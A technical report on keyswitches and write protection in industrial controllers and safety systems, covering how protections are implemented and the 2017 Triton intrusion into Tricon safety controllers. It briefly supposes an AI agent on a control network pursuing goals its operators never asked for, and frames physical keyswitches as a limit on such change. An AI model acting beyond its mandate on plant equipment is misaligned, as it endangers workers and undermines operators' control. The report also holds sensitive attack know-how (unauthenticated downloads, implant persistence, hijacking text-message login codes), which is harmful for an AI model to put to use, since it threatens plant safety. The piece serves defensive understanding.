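# Controller keyswitches and hardware write protection as a barrier against software-initiated changes

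## What are keyswitches and write-protect settings on industrial controllers?

A controller keyswitch is a physical switch on an industrial controller, often worked by a removable key, that selects the controller's mode of operation. The mode determines whether anyone can load a new program into the controller. Official advisories also call it the mode switch. It helps prevent unwanted changes to machines that can hurt people. Some controllers have other protections with the same purpose, such as a jumper on the circuit board, a memory chip that ordinary programming cannot alter, or a password or setting in software.

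Most industrial controllers are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), computers that read sensors, run a control program and update the outputs that drive valves, pumps and motors, repeating this cycle within milliseconds. *SoK* (López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 133 papers on PLC security, traces PLCs back to the Modicon 084 of 1968. Before that, factories controlled their processes with panels of relays, which are electrically operated switches, and changing a process meant changing the panel. Because a PLC runs a stored program, an engineer can change the process by rewriting the program, without altering the hardware.

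A safety controller is built much like a PLC, but it operates separately from normal control and shuts the process down if it becomes dangerous. For example, if a PLC holds the pressure in a vessel at a chosen level, the safety controller monitors the pressure independently and cuts the feed when it climbs too high. A recurring example in the literature is the Triconex Tricon, which runs three main processors in parallel so that protection continues if one fails. A safety controller may not have to act for years, so a bad change to its program can also go unnoticed for years.

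Engineers program both kinds of controller from an engineering workstation, an ordinary computer running the vendor's software. That software is Logix Designer for Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers and TriStation for Triconex. The engineer writes the program in one of a few standard languages, and the software compiles it and sends it to the controller over a cable or a network. The controller's firmware, its own operating software, then stores and runs the program. Nobody has to be at the controller for any of this. As López-Morales and colleagues note, the designers of many controller protocols left out strong security features, so a controller may have little way to distinguish the engineer's workstation from another computer that sends the same messages.

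### Four kinds of change

"Changing" a controller can mean at least four different things, and a protection that stops one of them may not stop another.

A logic download loads a new or changed control program into the controller. It may replace the whole program or only part of it, and TriStation has a separate command for each, Download All and Download Change. An online edit, in which an engineer alters the program while it is running, also changes the instructions the controller follows.

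A variable write changes a value that the program uses, but not the program itself. For example, suppose a tank's program opens a drain valve when the level passes 80 percent. A logic download could delete that rule, while a variable write could change the 80 to 200, so that the rule remains but never takes effect. Someone who compared the program's instructions with the approved copy would find no difference. Variable writes are also much harder to forbid than downloads, because operators routinely use them to change setpoints from their screens.

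A start or stop command determines whether the program runs at all. Stopping a controller is not always safe. When a Logix controller leaves its run mode for a program mode, its outputs go to a preset state, and Rockwell Automation's *Controller Operation Modes* warns that this can itself create a dangerous situation. MITRE ATT&CK's *Change Operating Mode* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes how attackers can change the mode to reach engineering functions such as program download, which many controllers accept only in certain modes. The entry adds that a person can select the mode with a key on the face of the controller, but on some products software can select it as well.

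Firmware replacement changes the controller's own operating software. Modern PLCs can load new firmware from a memory card or over the network. This used to take more work. Invensys' *Planning and Installation Guide for Tricon v9–v10 Systems* (2009) has an appendix on replacing the firmware chips on the controller's modules. Firmware replacement is more fundamental than the other changes because firmware runs the control program and enforces most of the protections.

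### What each switch position permits

The usual positions are RUN, REMOTE and PROGRAM, but manufacturers define them differently. The table describes the switches on two controllers, based on their manufacturers' documentation. The Logix switch has three positions but five modes, because software can choose among three modes when the switch is in REM (remote). The Tricon switch has four positions.

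| Controller and position | Logic download | Variable write | Start, stop or mode command from software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logix, RUN | No, and no online edits | Not on the list of prohibitions | No |
| Logix, REM, in Remote Run | No, but online edits yes | Not on the list of prohibitions | Yes |
| Logix, REM, in Remote Test | No, but online edits yes | Not on the list of prohibitions | Yes |
| Logix, REM, in Remote Program | Yes | Not on the list of prohibitions | Yes |
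| Logix, PROG | Yes | Not on the list of prohibitions | No |
| Tricon, RUN | No (read-only) | No, unless the control program opens a window for it | Not listed |
| Tricon, REMOTE | No | Yes | Not listed |
| Tricon, PROGRAM | Yes | Yes | Yes, TriStation has control |
| Tricon, STOP | Not listed | Not listed | TriStation can prevent the halt |

REMOTE is the position most likely to mislead. On the Tricon, it lets outside software write variables but not download logic. On a Logix controller, it means roughly that software can choose the mode. The controller does not accept downloads in Remote Run, but the engineering software can switch it to Remote Program, where it does. Even in Remote Run, the software can edit the running program online.

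The switch's position also does not fully determine the controller's mode. Dragos' *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* explains that turning a Logix key from RUN to REMOTE leaves the controller in Remote Run, whereas turning it from PROGRAM to REMOTE leaves it in Remote Program, with the control program halted. To restart the program, technicians have to turn the key to RUN and then back to REMOTE, or change the mode from the workstation, which surprises those who expect it to restart by itself.

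RUN is the strict position on both controllers, but its restrictions differ. In RUN, the Tricon rejects changes to program variables, but its control program can call a function that lets outside computers write for a set period. Rockwell lists downloads, online edits and mode changes from software as prohibited in RUN. The list does not include variable writes, and a Logix controller in RUN keeps exchanging data with other controllers.

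The table omits firmware because the two documents cover it unevenly. Rockwell Automation's *Change the Operation Mode* lists firmware updates among the actions that RUN prohibits, while the Tricon guide's description of the four positions does not mention firmware.

The Tricon's STOP position halts the control program, but an engineer can use TriStation to prevent the halt. According to the Invensys manual, STOP is the only position the software can override, which implies that no TriStation command overrides the other three. That statement does not establish how the controller enforces a position or whether anything else can bypass it.

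### From shop-floor lock to network defence

Rob Hulsebos of Forescout, an industrial security company, dates the mode switch to the 1970s and says it was meant to prevent unwanted changes by local staff. Its designers were not thinking about hackers. Whoever held the key could turn the switch to PROGRAM and load a program. Good practice was to turn it back to RUN afterwards and take the key away.

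Patents from the period support his account. Casto, DeLong and colleagues (1978) worked for Allen-Bradley, whose controllers Rockwell Automation now sells. Their patent, *Program protection module for programmable controller*, addresses the risk that a customer's own staff, who needed a programming panel to edit ordinary parts of the program, might also alter a critical part, with or without permission. The module held a master copy of the critical part in memory that the panel could not reach. Each time someone switched the controller to run, the module compared the master copy with the one in the controller's program, instruction by instruction. If they differed, it raised an alarm and the controller did not execute the protected part. This is an indirect form of write protection, because the critical part can still be changed but the controller will not run the changed version.

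Two years later, *Program loader for programmable controller* (1980), a patent by Struger, Grants and Grudowski, also of Allen-Bradley, dealt with the switch itself and listed control over who may enter and change the program among its aims. The plant could lock the cabinet that housed the mode switch, or fit a switch with a keylock. But the invention was mainly meant for convenience. Programmers wanted to work in a clean, quiet room away from the machinery, so the inventors gave the switch a position called RUN/PROGRAM LOAD, which let a programmer at a distant terminal select the mode from the keyboard. This position looks very much like the ancestor of today's REMOTE, which would make the weak position a deliberate feature about as old as the lock.

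The arrangement soon appeared in products. Rockwell Automation's *Bulletin 1772 Mini-PLC-2/15 Programmable Controller Assembly and Installation Manual*, for an early Allen-Bradley model, lists four keyswitch positions: PROG, TEST, RUN and RUN/PROG. In RUN/PROG, a connected terminal could put the controller into remote run, remote program or remote test mode, which are nearly the names that Logix controllers use now. RUN blocked more than it does on the controller's successors, because it prevented changes to the data table as well as to the program. The controller also had a second protection that did not depend on the key. When a programmed memory chip was in its socket, the program and everything else above a certain memory address could not be altered by programming.

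Meanwhile, manufacturers were connecting controllers to each other. Allen-Bradley's Data Highway could join up to 64 controllers and computers on a single 10,000-foot cable, according to Rockwell Automation's manual for one of its adapter modules. Ethernet came later. López-Morales and colleagues note that the older Siemens S7-300 needed an expansion module to use Ethernet, while its successor, the S7-1500, has up to four Ethernet ports. As more computers could reach the controller, the switch was needed to stop changes by strangers, and not just by a colleague with a programming terminal.

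This second role was official advice by March 2010, when ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, published *Authentication Vulnerability in Rockwell PLC-5 and SLC 5/0x Controllers* (2010). The software protections were vulnerable because an attacker on the link between a controller and its programming software could intercept and decipher the password, or pose as a trusted copy of the software and change the program. One of the nine recommended measures was to turn the key to RUN to disable remote programming over the network where possible. The next was for owners of SLC controllers to switch on a separate protection for critical data files. Rockwell and ICS-CERT evidently did not expect one measure to protect both the program and its data.

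The advice has barely changed since. In its current hardening guidance for Logix controllers, Rockwell Automation tells owners to put the mode switch in RUN, and its instructions for keyed models add that they should then remove the key. Rockwell Automation launched its newest model, the ControlLogix 5590, in October 2025 (Rockwell Automation, 2025). Its *ControlLogix 5590 Controllers* describes a three-position toggle switch in place of the key. The toggle has the same positions and the same prohibitions in RUN, but anyone who can open the cabinet can flip it. Preventing this depends on securing the cabinet door, one of the two options in the 1980 patent. The toggle should protect as well as a key against messages arriving over the network.

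### The claim under test

Mustard and Ayala (2023), in *Security Resides in PLC Run Mode*, write that a controller in Run cannot be modified, either locally or over the network. They call the key switch "the most effective means to prevent unauthorized modification" of critical controller code. Dragos, an industrial security company, says the 2017 attack in which the Triton malware reached Triconex safety controllers would not have succeeded if the key had been in RUN.

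The reasoning is that software can reach a controller only by sending it messages, and no message can turn a key. If the controller rejects changes in RUN, and someone can take it out of RUN only by hand, then it doesn't matter who or what sends the messages. This holds even if the sender has stolen the password, taken over the engineering workstation, or found a flaw that nobody else knows about. A password has to withstand every method of learning or bypassing it, and the owner can't list those methods in advance. A physical switch is attractive because it seems to spare the owner that problem.

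The same reasoning ought to apply to AI. A plant might connect an AI assistant to its engineering software, or give an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) access to the control network. However capable the system is, and whether it is mistaken, misused or pursuing something its operators never asked for, it can only send messages, like any other software. A controller in RUN should therefore be safe from it too.

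This strong form of the claim depends on details that the switch's label does not settle. Hulsebos points out that the protection depends on whether the switch controls a circuit that blocks writing to the program memory or provides a signal that software reads and could ignore. The claim also assumes that "changes" means all four kinds, but the Logix documentation for RUN does not rule out variable writes. And the claim covers only part of AI-mediated change, which here means any change to a controller that an AI system makes, proposes or writes, whoever loads it. The switch is still working as designed when an engineer turns the key at the cabinet to load a program that an AI system wrote.

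## Is the protection a circuit, a signal read by firmware, or a password?

Two controllers with the same key on the front and the same RUN position can block a logic download in different ways. An engineer at the workstation would see a failed download in both cases.

The protection is hardwired if the switch itself breaks the path a download has to travel, with no software involved. It is firmware-read if the download reaches the processor and firmware reads the switch to determine whether to block it. Many controllers have neither and rely on a software lock, which is a password or setting with no physical part. An intruder faces a very different task depending on whether they have to get past wiring, code or a secret. Manufacturers' labels are a poor guide to which type a controller has.

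### Hardwired protection

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) provides a usefully exact definition. A reactor's protection system stops fission and starts cooling when something goes wrong. It typically consists of four independent sets of equipment, which the NRC calls divisions. The system acts when at least two divisions signal for it to, so one faulty division can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. A workstation that could alter all four divisions at once would defeat the purpose of having independent sets.

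Under Point 10 of DI&C-ISG-04, the NRC's interim guidance on digital communication in safety systems, hardwired interlocks or physical disconnection of maintenance equipment should prevent changes to a division's software while the division is operating. The NRC restates Point 10 in its safety evaluation of a new protection system for Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. A workstation may still change setpoints when the channel concerned is out of service, or through a shared memory that keeps outside messages away from the safety processor. Even then, a physical measure should stop the workstation from changing more than one division at a time. Unplugging the cable is sufficient, as is a keylock switch, provided that the switch opens the data circuit or interrupts the connection by hardwired logic.

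The NRC then defines hardwired logic as circuitry that physically interrupts the flow of information. Its example is an electronic AND gate that uses no software or firmware. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. The switch sets one input, and the data line feeds the other.

| Switch input | Data bit from the workstation | Bit that reaches the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (locked) | 0 | 0 |
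| 0 (locked) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (enabled) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (enabled) | 1 | 1 |

If the workstation sends the bits 101101, the gate outputs 101101 when the switch is enabled and 000000 when it is locked. Any other message sent while the switch is locked also becomes all zeros. The controller's firmware then has nothing to interpret, so neither a flaw in the code that interprets messages nor a stolen password can help the sender. The NRC allows software to log the switch's position or to help the system cope with the open circuit, but it states, "Provisions that rely on software to effect the disconnection are not acceptable."

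An intruder can get a message through this circuit only if the switch input becomes 1, which takes a person at the cabinet or a broken component. But the gate protects only the wire it sits on, so an intruder could bypass it through a second network port or a memory-card slot if those didn't have gates of their own. The gate also doesn't filter messages by content. If a technician turns the key for an hour of legitimate work, everything sent on the line during that hour gets through, including anything sent by malware on the workstation.

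A crude hardwired block could also leave operators without current readings. Much of the traffic to a controller consists of read requests, such as those an operator's screen sends to get the current pressure, and a switch that cuts the incoming line would block them.

The Diablo Canyon design includes the Advanced Logic System (ALS), a Westinghouse product that has no processor. It uses field programmable gate arrays, chips that engineers configure as circuits and that don't run a program in the usual sense. The ALS reports its status over two lines that can transmit but cannot receive. Two-way communication needs a separate link, the Test ALS Bus, which staff connect only for testing and maintenance. They have to plug in the cable and activate an enabling input, and the control room gets an indication when they do. Even with the bus active, the connected workstation can adjust setpoints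 and other parameters but not the safety logic. To change the logic, someone has to remove a circuit board and use special tools.

The claim that no message can change the controller is more or less literally true for the ALS logic, and it is true for the setpoints while the cable is unplugged.

Point 10 is guidance, though, and it has since moved to another document. NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls* lists DI&C-ISG-04 as closed, with its content incorporated into Revision 4 of a regulatory guide, RG 1.152, in July 2023. NRC (2023) announced that this revision endorses a 2016 standard from the engineering body IEEE, with some exceptions and clarifications. The NRC does not require compliance with its regulatory guides, which describe methods that its staff find acceptable. A plant can propose another method, as Diablo Canyon's owner, Pacific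 Gas and Electric, did for the rest of its system.

### Firmware-read protection

The rest of the system consists of Tricons, so the NRC had to judge their keyswitch by the same rule. Invensys, the manufacturer, had already described how the switch works in *Tricon Applications in Nuclear Reactor Protection Systems* (2012), a submission on how the controller complies with the NRC's guidance.

The key turns three switch sections together, each wired to one of the three main processors. Each processor reads its section as a two-bit number: 00 for STOP, 01 for PROGRAM, 10 for RUN and 11 for REMOTE. The processors then compare readings and vote, and the firmware acts on the winning value.

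The communication module receives a request to write a variable and passes it to the main processors, which also vote on the message. They carry it out if remote access is enabled and the plant's engineers have opened the variable to outside writing by giving it a numbered read/write address. With the key in RUN, the processors ignore the request, but it has already reached the processors that run the safety program. An AND gate in the line would have stopped it before it reached the communication module.

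Invensys built this arrangement to survive faults, and it looks well suited to that. A single flipped bit can change RUN to REMOTE or STOP, but changing it to PROGRAM takes two. If one processor misreads its section of the switch, the other two outvote it.

The vote protects against one processor disagreeing with the others, but it doesn't help if all three run the same wrong code, because they will then agree. This could happen if the instructions that act on the key's position contain a flaw, or if an attacker has altered them on all three processors. The NRC had a related concern about accidental faults at Diablo Canyon. It found the Tricon part of the system neither diverse enough nor simple enough to rule out a software failure common to all of it. Pacific Gas and Electric therefore had to analyse accidents on the assumption that every safety function relying on the Tricons had failed.

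In its submission dated February 6, 2012, Invensys called the keyswitch a "physical interlock" under Point 10 and entered "None" in the column for deviations from the guidance. The next day, the company sent the NRC comments on the agency's draft general safety evaluation of the Tricon. NRC's *Resolution of Comments by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* reproduces them with the staff's replies. Invensys proposed, and the NRC accepted, wording that said the keyswitch does not provide the physical disconnect or interruption by hardwired logic that Point 10 requires, but "instead sets 2 bits within the software" to change the Tricon's operating mode.

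That is about as clear an admission as anyone could want, and it sits oddly beside the "None" of the day before.

In the Diablo Canyon evaluation, the NRC again found that the Tricon "does not fully meet" Point 10 and that its keyswitch relies on software, although a stock sentence a few lines earlier concludes that the system complies. The NRC accepted the design without requiring a hardwired keyswitch because Pacific Gas and Electric showed that the plant did not depend on the switch alone. Each maintenance workstation can communicate only with the Tricon in its own division, site procedures control who gets the key, and an alarm sounds in the control room whenever the switch leaves RUN.

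The protection depends a good deal on procedures. The NRC's draft of the general evaluation said that TriStation should not be connected to the Tricon during safety operation and that plants should prevent the connection. Leaving the cable unplugged would have been the simplest kind of hardwired protection. Invensys objected that its own report contained no such restriction, and the NRC agreed to new wording, under which the workstation is "not normally connected" and plant-specific procedures control the connection. The NRC would review those procedures when a plant applied to install the system.

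### What "physical" means on a switch that software can override

Software can also override the Tricon's keyswitch. TriStation can prevent the halt in STOP, and the control program can open a window for writes in RUN. It does this with a function block named GATENB ("gate enable"), according to Midnight Blue, a security research company that analysed the Triton malware in January 2018.

Neither override is a defect, since plants need to adjust setpoints without taking a whole safety controller out of RUN. The gate function lets them do this in a limited way. The NRC explains that at Diablo Canyon, the Tricon opens the gate only after someone has used a separate switch to take the affected function out of service and the maintenance workstation has confirmed that it is out of service. The switch also sets off an alarm. This design is sensible and more cautious than leaving the key in REMOTE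 all day.

But an override can work only if software reads the key's position and decides how to act on it, so software could not override an AND gate. The GATENB function also lets the control program set some of the restrictions that apply in RUN. A program downloaded while the key was in PROGRAM can therefore leave those restrictions looser once the key is back in RUN.

The Tricon's key and the wires from its switch to the processors are physical, but the controller uses code to refuse changes. The term "physical interlock" can therefore mislead a buyer, who will probably assume that the refusal is physical too.

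If firmware reads the key's position, an intruder who wants to change the controller in RUN has to defeat the code that checks it. The intruder could exploit a flaw in how the firmware handles messages, alter the firmware or its working memory, or use an override that the plant has programmed in. Midnight Blue found that once attackers had placed the Triton implant in memory with the key in PROGRAM, the implant was built to accept further changes in any key position.

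A keyswitch read by firmware is still much better than a password. An attacker who has taken over the engineering workstation and knows every credential in the plant has no standard command to take a Tricon out of RUN. They need either a flaw in the controller or earlier access to it, and both take skill and time. The protection is roughly as good as the firmware, which an owner usually can't inspect.

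### Jumpers, DIP switches and memory-protect inputs

A jumper is a small removable link that joins two pins on a circuit board, and a DIP switch is a row of tiny switches mounted on the board. Either can be part of a protection circuit or a signal read by firmware, depending on what its pins connect to. Both seem more solid than a keyswitch because someone has to open the housing to reach them, but that doesn't determine which kind of protection they provide.

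Many memory chips have a write-protect pin. On a simple chip, the right voltage on this pin makes the chip ignore every command from the processor to store new data. A jumper that holds the pin at that voltage is hardwired protection. If the jumper instead connects to a processor input that firmware checks before storing anything, the protection is firmware-read. The jumper looks the same in both cases. Some flash memory chips fall between the two, because the pin takes effect only after software has set a register inside the chip.

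These small switches matter most on smart transmitters, which are sensors with their own processors. The processor lets engineers read and change the transmitter's settings through digital messages, often over the same pair of wires that carries the measurement. A keyswitch on the controller doesn't protect those settings, and changing them can disable a safety function without any change to the controller.

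For example, a pressure transmitter with a range of 0 to 10 bar reports pressure as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so 8 bar gives 4 + 16 × 0.8 = 16.8 milliamps. If someone changes the transmitter's range to 0 to 20 bar, the same 8 bar gives 4 + 16 × 0.4 = 10.4 milliamps, which the safety controller, still configured for the old range, reads as 4 bar. If the controller should shut the process down at 9 bar, it will now do so only when the real pressure reaches 18 bar, even though its program is intact and its key may have been in RUN the whole time.

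IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires write protection on smart sensors to prevent inadvertent changes from a remote location, unless a safety review allows both reading and writing. The requirement addresses mistakes, such as a technician selecting the wrong device, much as the Tricon's voting addresses failed components. The standard doesn't prescribe a circuit, so on its face a transmitter could comply with a hardwired jumper, a jumper read by firmware, or perhaps even a software setting.

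The Rosemount 3051, a widely used pressure transmitter, has a security switch on its electronics that, when on, makes the transmitter reject changes to its configuration. Like most such manuals, the transmitter's manual describes this effect but not the circuit behind it. The processor has to interpret each incoming command anyway, so its firmware most likely reads the switch too. An owner who needs to be certain would have to ask the manufacturer for the schematic, or at least for a written answer to Hulsebos' question.

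Omron's CJ-series controllers have a DIP switch on the processor unit, and its first pin write-protects the user program. An engineer can't load a new program until somebody opens a small cover and flips the pin. Other equipment can still write to the controller's data memory, where the program keeps its working values. Here too, the documentation describes what the switch does but not how it works, so the cautious assumption is that firmware reads it.

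Schneider Electric's Modicon M580 more clearly uses a signal read by firmware, because its protection depends on one of the ordinary inputs that the controller reads. The "memory protect" option in its engineering software ties protection to that input, and the plant can wire a key-operated switch to it. While the input is on, the controller rejects new programs and online edits but still accepts start and stop commands. The protection exists only if an engineer has ticked the option in the project, and you can't tell that from seeing a key on the cabinet door.

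### Software locks

A software lock has no physical part, so its protection depends entirely on a secret or a setting, and on where the check happens. The Tricon is a convenient example because it has several software locks in addition to its key.

An engineer can protect a TriStation project with a password. According to Midnight Blue, the workstation software checks this password when someone opens the project. That may keep a colleague out of the file, but it doesn't stop an attacker who communicates with the controller using their own software, as the Triton attackers did. A second password governs connections to the controller itself. It has a published default and takes effect only after an engineer downloads a project containing it to the controller. Because the TriStation protocol is unencrypted, Midnight Blue expects that anyone who can observe the traffic could probably bypass this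 password too.

Some Tricon communication modules also support access lists, which assign network addresses no access, read-only access or read/write access. Such a list would have hindered Triton only if it had blocked the computer the attackers were using, and a sender can forge a network address.

Siemens relies on software locks for its current S7 controllers. The S7-1200 and S7-1500 have four access levels: full access, read access, HMI access and no access. (HMI, or human-machine interface, refers to the operators' screens.) At read access, anyone can read the program, but loading a new one takes a password. At HMI access, reading the program takes a password too, but operators' screens can still read and write values without one. Only the "no access" level requires a password for the screens as well. Of the four kinds of change, the two middle levels therefore block logic downloads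 but leave variable writes open.

The mode switch on an S7-1500 selects RUN or STOP. RUN means only that the program is running, not that it is protected against changes. Early models of the older S7-300 had a key with two running positions, one that permitted programming and one that did not. On the S7-1500, the access level now controls this.

An intruder must learn the password, take over a workstation that has already supplied it, or find a flaw in the scheme. In October 2022, Siemens and the security company Claroty disclosed such a flaw. Claroty's researchers had extracted a private cryptographic key that was built into the S7-1200 and S7-1500 and was the same throughout each product family. An attacker with this key could get past all four access levels. Siemens had by then introduced firmware that gives each controller its own keys, but owners had to install it and update their projects.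 The US government's 2010 advisory on Allen-Bradley passwords described much the same situation.

Some controllers let software change the mode without a switch. On Omron's NJ and NX series, for example, engineers change between run and program modes from the programming software. MITRE's catalogue records that INCONTROLLER, a set of attack tools that US agencies disclosed in April 2022, can change the operating mode of Omron controllers over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. An attacker with that access can change the mode like any other setting, so the mode is not a barrier to them.

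A virtual PLC is a controller's firmware running as a program on an ordinary server or industrial computer, with its inputs and outputs connected over a network. Siemens sells one, the S7-1500V, and so does CODESYS, whose software runs inside many manufacturers' controllers. There is no front panel, so the mode switch is a button on a screen. The owner must also trust whoever administers the server, because that person, or malware with the same rights, can stop the virtual controller, replace it with a modified copy or restore an old version, and a password inside the controller can't prevent this. The arrangement has real benefits for plants, such as quick replacement after a hardware failure, but it rules out a lock that software on the same machine can't reach.

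### Tying a software lock to a key

An owner whose controller has only passwords can still get some of the benefit of a key. On the S7-1500, the control program can switch the access-level passwords on and off with the ENDIS_PW instruction. An engineer can wire a key-operated switch to a spare input and have the program pass its state to this instruction. With the key off, the controller rejects even the correct password. Somebody who has stolen the password from a workstation then also needs a person at the cabinet to turn the key.

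This turns a software lock into firmware-read protection, with one extra weakness. The link between key and lock is a few lines in the control program, so anyone who manages to change the program can delete it. The key normally prevents this, because changing the program requires a password that the key has disabled. It does not stop an attacker who can bypass the passwords, as the shared Siemens cryptographic key allowed. Engineers also need to test whether a workstation that logged in before the key was turned off keeps its access.

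The out-of-service switches at Diablo Canyon follow the same pattern in reverse, because they help to open a write window instead of closing one. Invensys suggests a more drastic version for the Tricon, in which the plant programs the controller to halt when someone turns the key to PROGRAM. Nobody could then change the program while the controller was still protecting the process, but the plant would have to be ready for the halt.

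The owner of a password-only controller can add hardwired protection by putting a switch outside the controller. A key-operated switch that disconnects the cable to the engineering workstation meets the NRC's description of a physical disconnect, and it works with any make of controller. But many controllers accept programming on the same port that carries their everyday data. Unless the plant can separate the two or do without the data, the cable has to stay connected and the protection has to be in the firmware.

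The table classifies the devices discussed here. In the last column, "ordinary commands" means the commands that the manufacturer's own software can send.

| Device and protection | Class | What it blocks | Can software alone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate with keylock switch (NRC's example) | Hardwired | Every message on that line | No |
| ALS, safety logic | Hardwired | Logic changes | No, someone has to remove a board |
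| ALS, test bus unplugged | Hardwired | Setpoint and parameter changes | No, until someone connects and enables the bus |
| Tricon key in RUN | Firmware-read | Logic downloads and variable writes | Partly: the control program can permit writes, and altered firmware could permit anything |
| Tricon key in STOP | Firmware-read | Running the control program | Yes, from TriStation |
| Rosemount 3051 security switch | Probably firmware-read | Changes to the transmitter's settings | Not by ordinary commands |
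| Omron CJ-series DIP switch | Probably firmware-read | Logic downloads | Not by ordinary commands |
| Modicon M580 memory-protect input | Firmware-read | Logic downloads and online edits | Not by ordinary commands, if the option is active |
| S7-1500 passwords tied to a key input | Firmware-read, through the control program | New logins with a password, and so logic downloads | Not by ordinary commands, unless a login is still open |
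| S7-1500 access level alone | Software lock | Logic downloads, and at the strictest level variable writes from screens | Yes, with the password or a flaw |
| Tricon passwords and access lists | Software lock | Connections or functions, depending on the settings | Yes, with the password or from a permitted address |
| Omron NJ and NX operating mode | Software setting | Little against an intruder who can change the mode | Yes, over the network |
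| Virtual PLC | Software lock | Whatever its passwords cover | Yes, including from the server that runs it |

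## What happened to the safety controllers attacked by Triton in 2017?

In 2017, intruders put malware into the memory of at least six Tricon safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Investigators named it Triton, Trisis and HatMan, and it was the first publicly known malware written to attack safety controllers. The controllers' keys were in PROGRAM when the intruders installed the malware, so Dragos and others cite the case as evidence that the keyswitch can block such an attack. That holds for the initial installation, but once the malware was in place, turning the key to RUN would neither have removed it nor stopped it from accepting commands.

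### The plant and the way in

US prosecutors did not name the plant when they brought charges over the attack. Hart Energy reported that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts had identified it as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea coast. E&E News, which published the fullest account of the attack, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) both use that name. But Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* that nobody had confidently identified the company.

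According to Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, the plant installed its Tricons in 2007, using a model released in 2001. The controllers monitored burners and sulfur recovery, among other things. If they had failed to act in an emergency, the plant could have exploded or released toxic hydrogen sulfide gas.

The plant's business network was meant to be well separated from its control network, but the firewall between them was badly configured, and the intruders had also broken into the plant's remote-access service. Accounts differ on how long they had been inside. Idaho National Laboratory, relying on the US indictment, says they were in the business network by May 2017. Jeffries and colleagues, citing the security company Mandiant, say they got in at least a year before they reached the safety system, and Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, has said they got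 in in 2014. Investigators also found unrelated malware that had been in the network for years, so some of the older traces may have come from someone else.

Around May 29, the intruders used stolen administrator credentials to reach the engineering workstation that programmed the Tricons, and they installed a backdoor on it. From there, they could send the Tricons anything an engineer could. They later disguised their attack program as the Triconex tool for reading the controllers' logs.

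### Two shutdowns, one investigation

At the start of June, the intruders tried an early version of the malware on one Tricon. Within minutes the controller detected a fault and triggered an emergency shutdown that lasted about a week. Idaho National Laboratory dates this to Friday, June 2, but Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who worked on the later investigation, said it happened on a Saturday evening.

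Nobody recognised an attack, and the people involved still disagree about why. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Gutmanis says that Schneider Electric, which makes the Triconex line, pulled the logs, checked the machine and blamed a mechanical failure. Schneider replied that it had not been on site. It said the plant had removed the main processors, which cut their power and wiped their memory, and sent them to a Schneider laboratory in California. According to Schneider, the laboratory could test only whether the hardware worked, and found that it did. E&E News instead reports that Schneider specialists ran tests at the plant. In CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), Gutmanis says the June investigation included no cybersecurity analysis.

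The intruders ran their programs several times in June and July. At 7:43 p.m. on August 4, emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline again. The engineers in the control room could see nothing wrong with the process. Early public reports mentioned one affected controller, but Gutmanis later said there were six.

The second outage lasted about ten days. Idaho National Laboratory describes it as a complete shutdown but puts the lost revenue at roughly $938,000. E&E News gives the company's annual sales as more than $9 billion. Ten days without any sales would cost about $250 million, so either most of the complex kept running or the $938,000 figure is wrong.

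This time, engineers looked beyond the controller and noticed unusual traffic between the business network and the control network. The plant called in a team from Saudi Aramco, its part-owner, that included Gutmanis. The team at first suspected an insider, but then found the attack tools on the engineering workstation, where the intruders had grown complacent and left them. CyberScoop reports that Schneider's technicians at first mistook the files for ordinary plant software.

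By mid-August, the intruders knew the plant had found them. They deleted their tools from the engineering workstations but tried to keep their access. When the plant added a second login step that sent codes by text message, they changed the phone numbers in the company's contact lists so the codes came to them. They later broke into a file server to read how the plant had responded, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

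### Attribution and the US indictment

The public learned of the attack in December 2017, when FireEye published a first analysis. FireEye, the security company that owned Mandiant, had taken over the investigation. It judged the activity consistent with a state preparing for an attack but did not name the state. Iran was an obvious suspect, and there was evidence that a group linked to its government had probed the plant's network.

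In October 2018, FireEye instead tied the intruders, with "high confidence", to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian government-owned institute in Moscow. Part of the evidence was that someone had been reading public reports about Triton from an internet address registered to the institute. But FireEye said it had no specific evidence to prove whether the institute had built Triton. Jeffries and colleagues miss this distinction when they write that Mandiant attributed the malware's development to the institute with high confidence.

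The US Treasury attributed the attack to the institute and imposed sanctions in 2020. On March 24, 2022, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there. The Record's *DOJ unseals indictments of four Russian gov't officials for cyberattacks* lists the three counts as conspiracy to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage one, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. An indictment is only an accusation, but this one names a person and gives specific dates, which FireEye's report did not. The same day, the FBI warned that the group was still active against energy companies worldwide.

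Nobody has established what the intruders wanted. Russia and Saudi Arabia were on good terms in 2017, and some observers think the intruders were using the plant for practice. According to Midnight Blue, investigators recovered no final component that would have caused damage. The intruders may have planned to add it once all the controllers were ready, or may not have started writing it.

### From an ordinary download to an implant

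The most detailed official analysis is *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, worked on with Schneider. It describes a two-stage attack in which the keyswitch matters only in the first stage.

The first stage was a logic download. The protocol that carries programs to a Tricon does not authenticate the sender. The attackers had written their own software to use it, so they did not need Schneider's programming software. They had probably learned the protocol by studying its traffic and a similar, documented protocol. Their program checked the key's position and whether the controller was running normally. With the key in PROGRAM, it then used Download Change to add a small program to the plant's own logic. Download Change doesn't require the controller to stop, so protection continued and the process kept running.

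Up to this point, the attackers had not broken anything in the controller. It accepted a download in PROGRAM, as it should.

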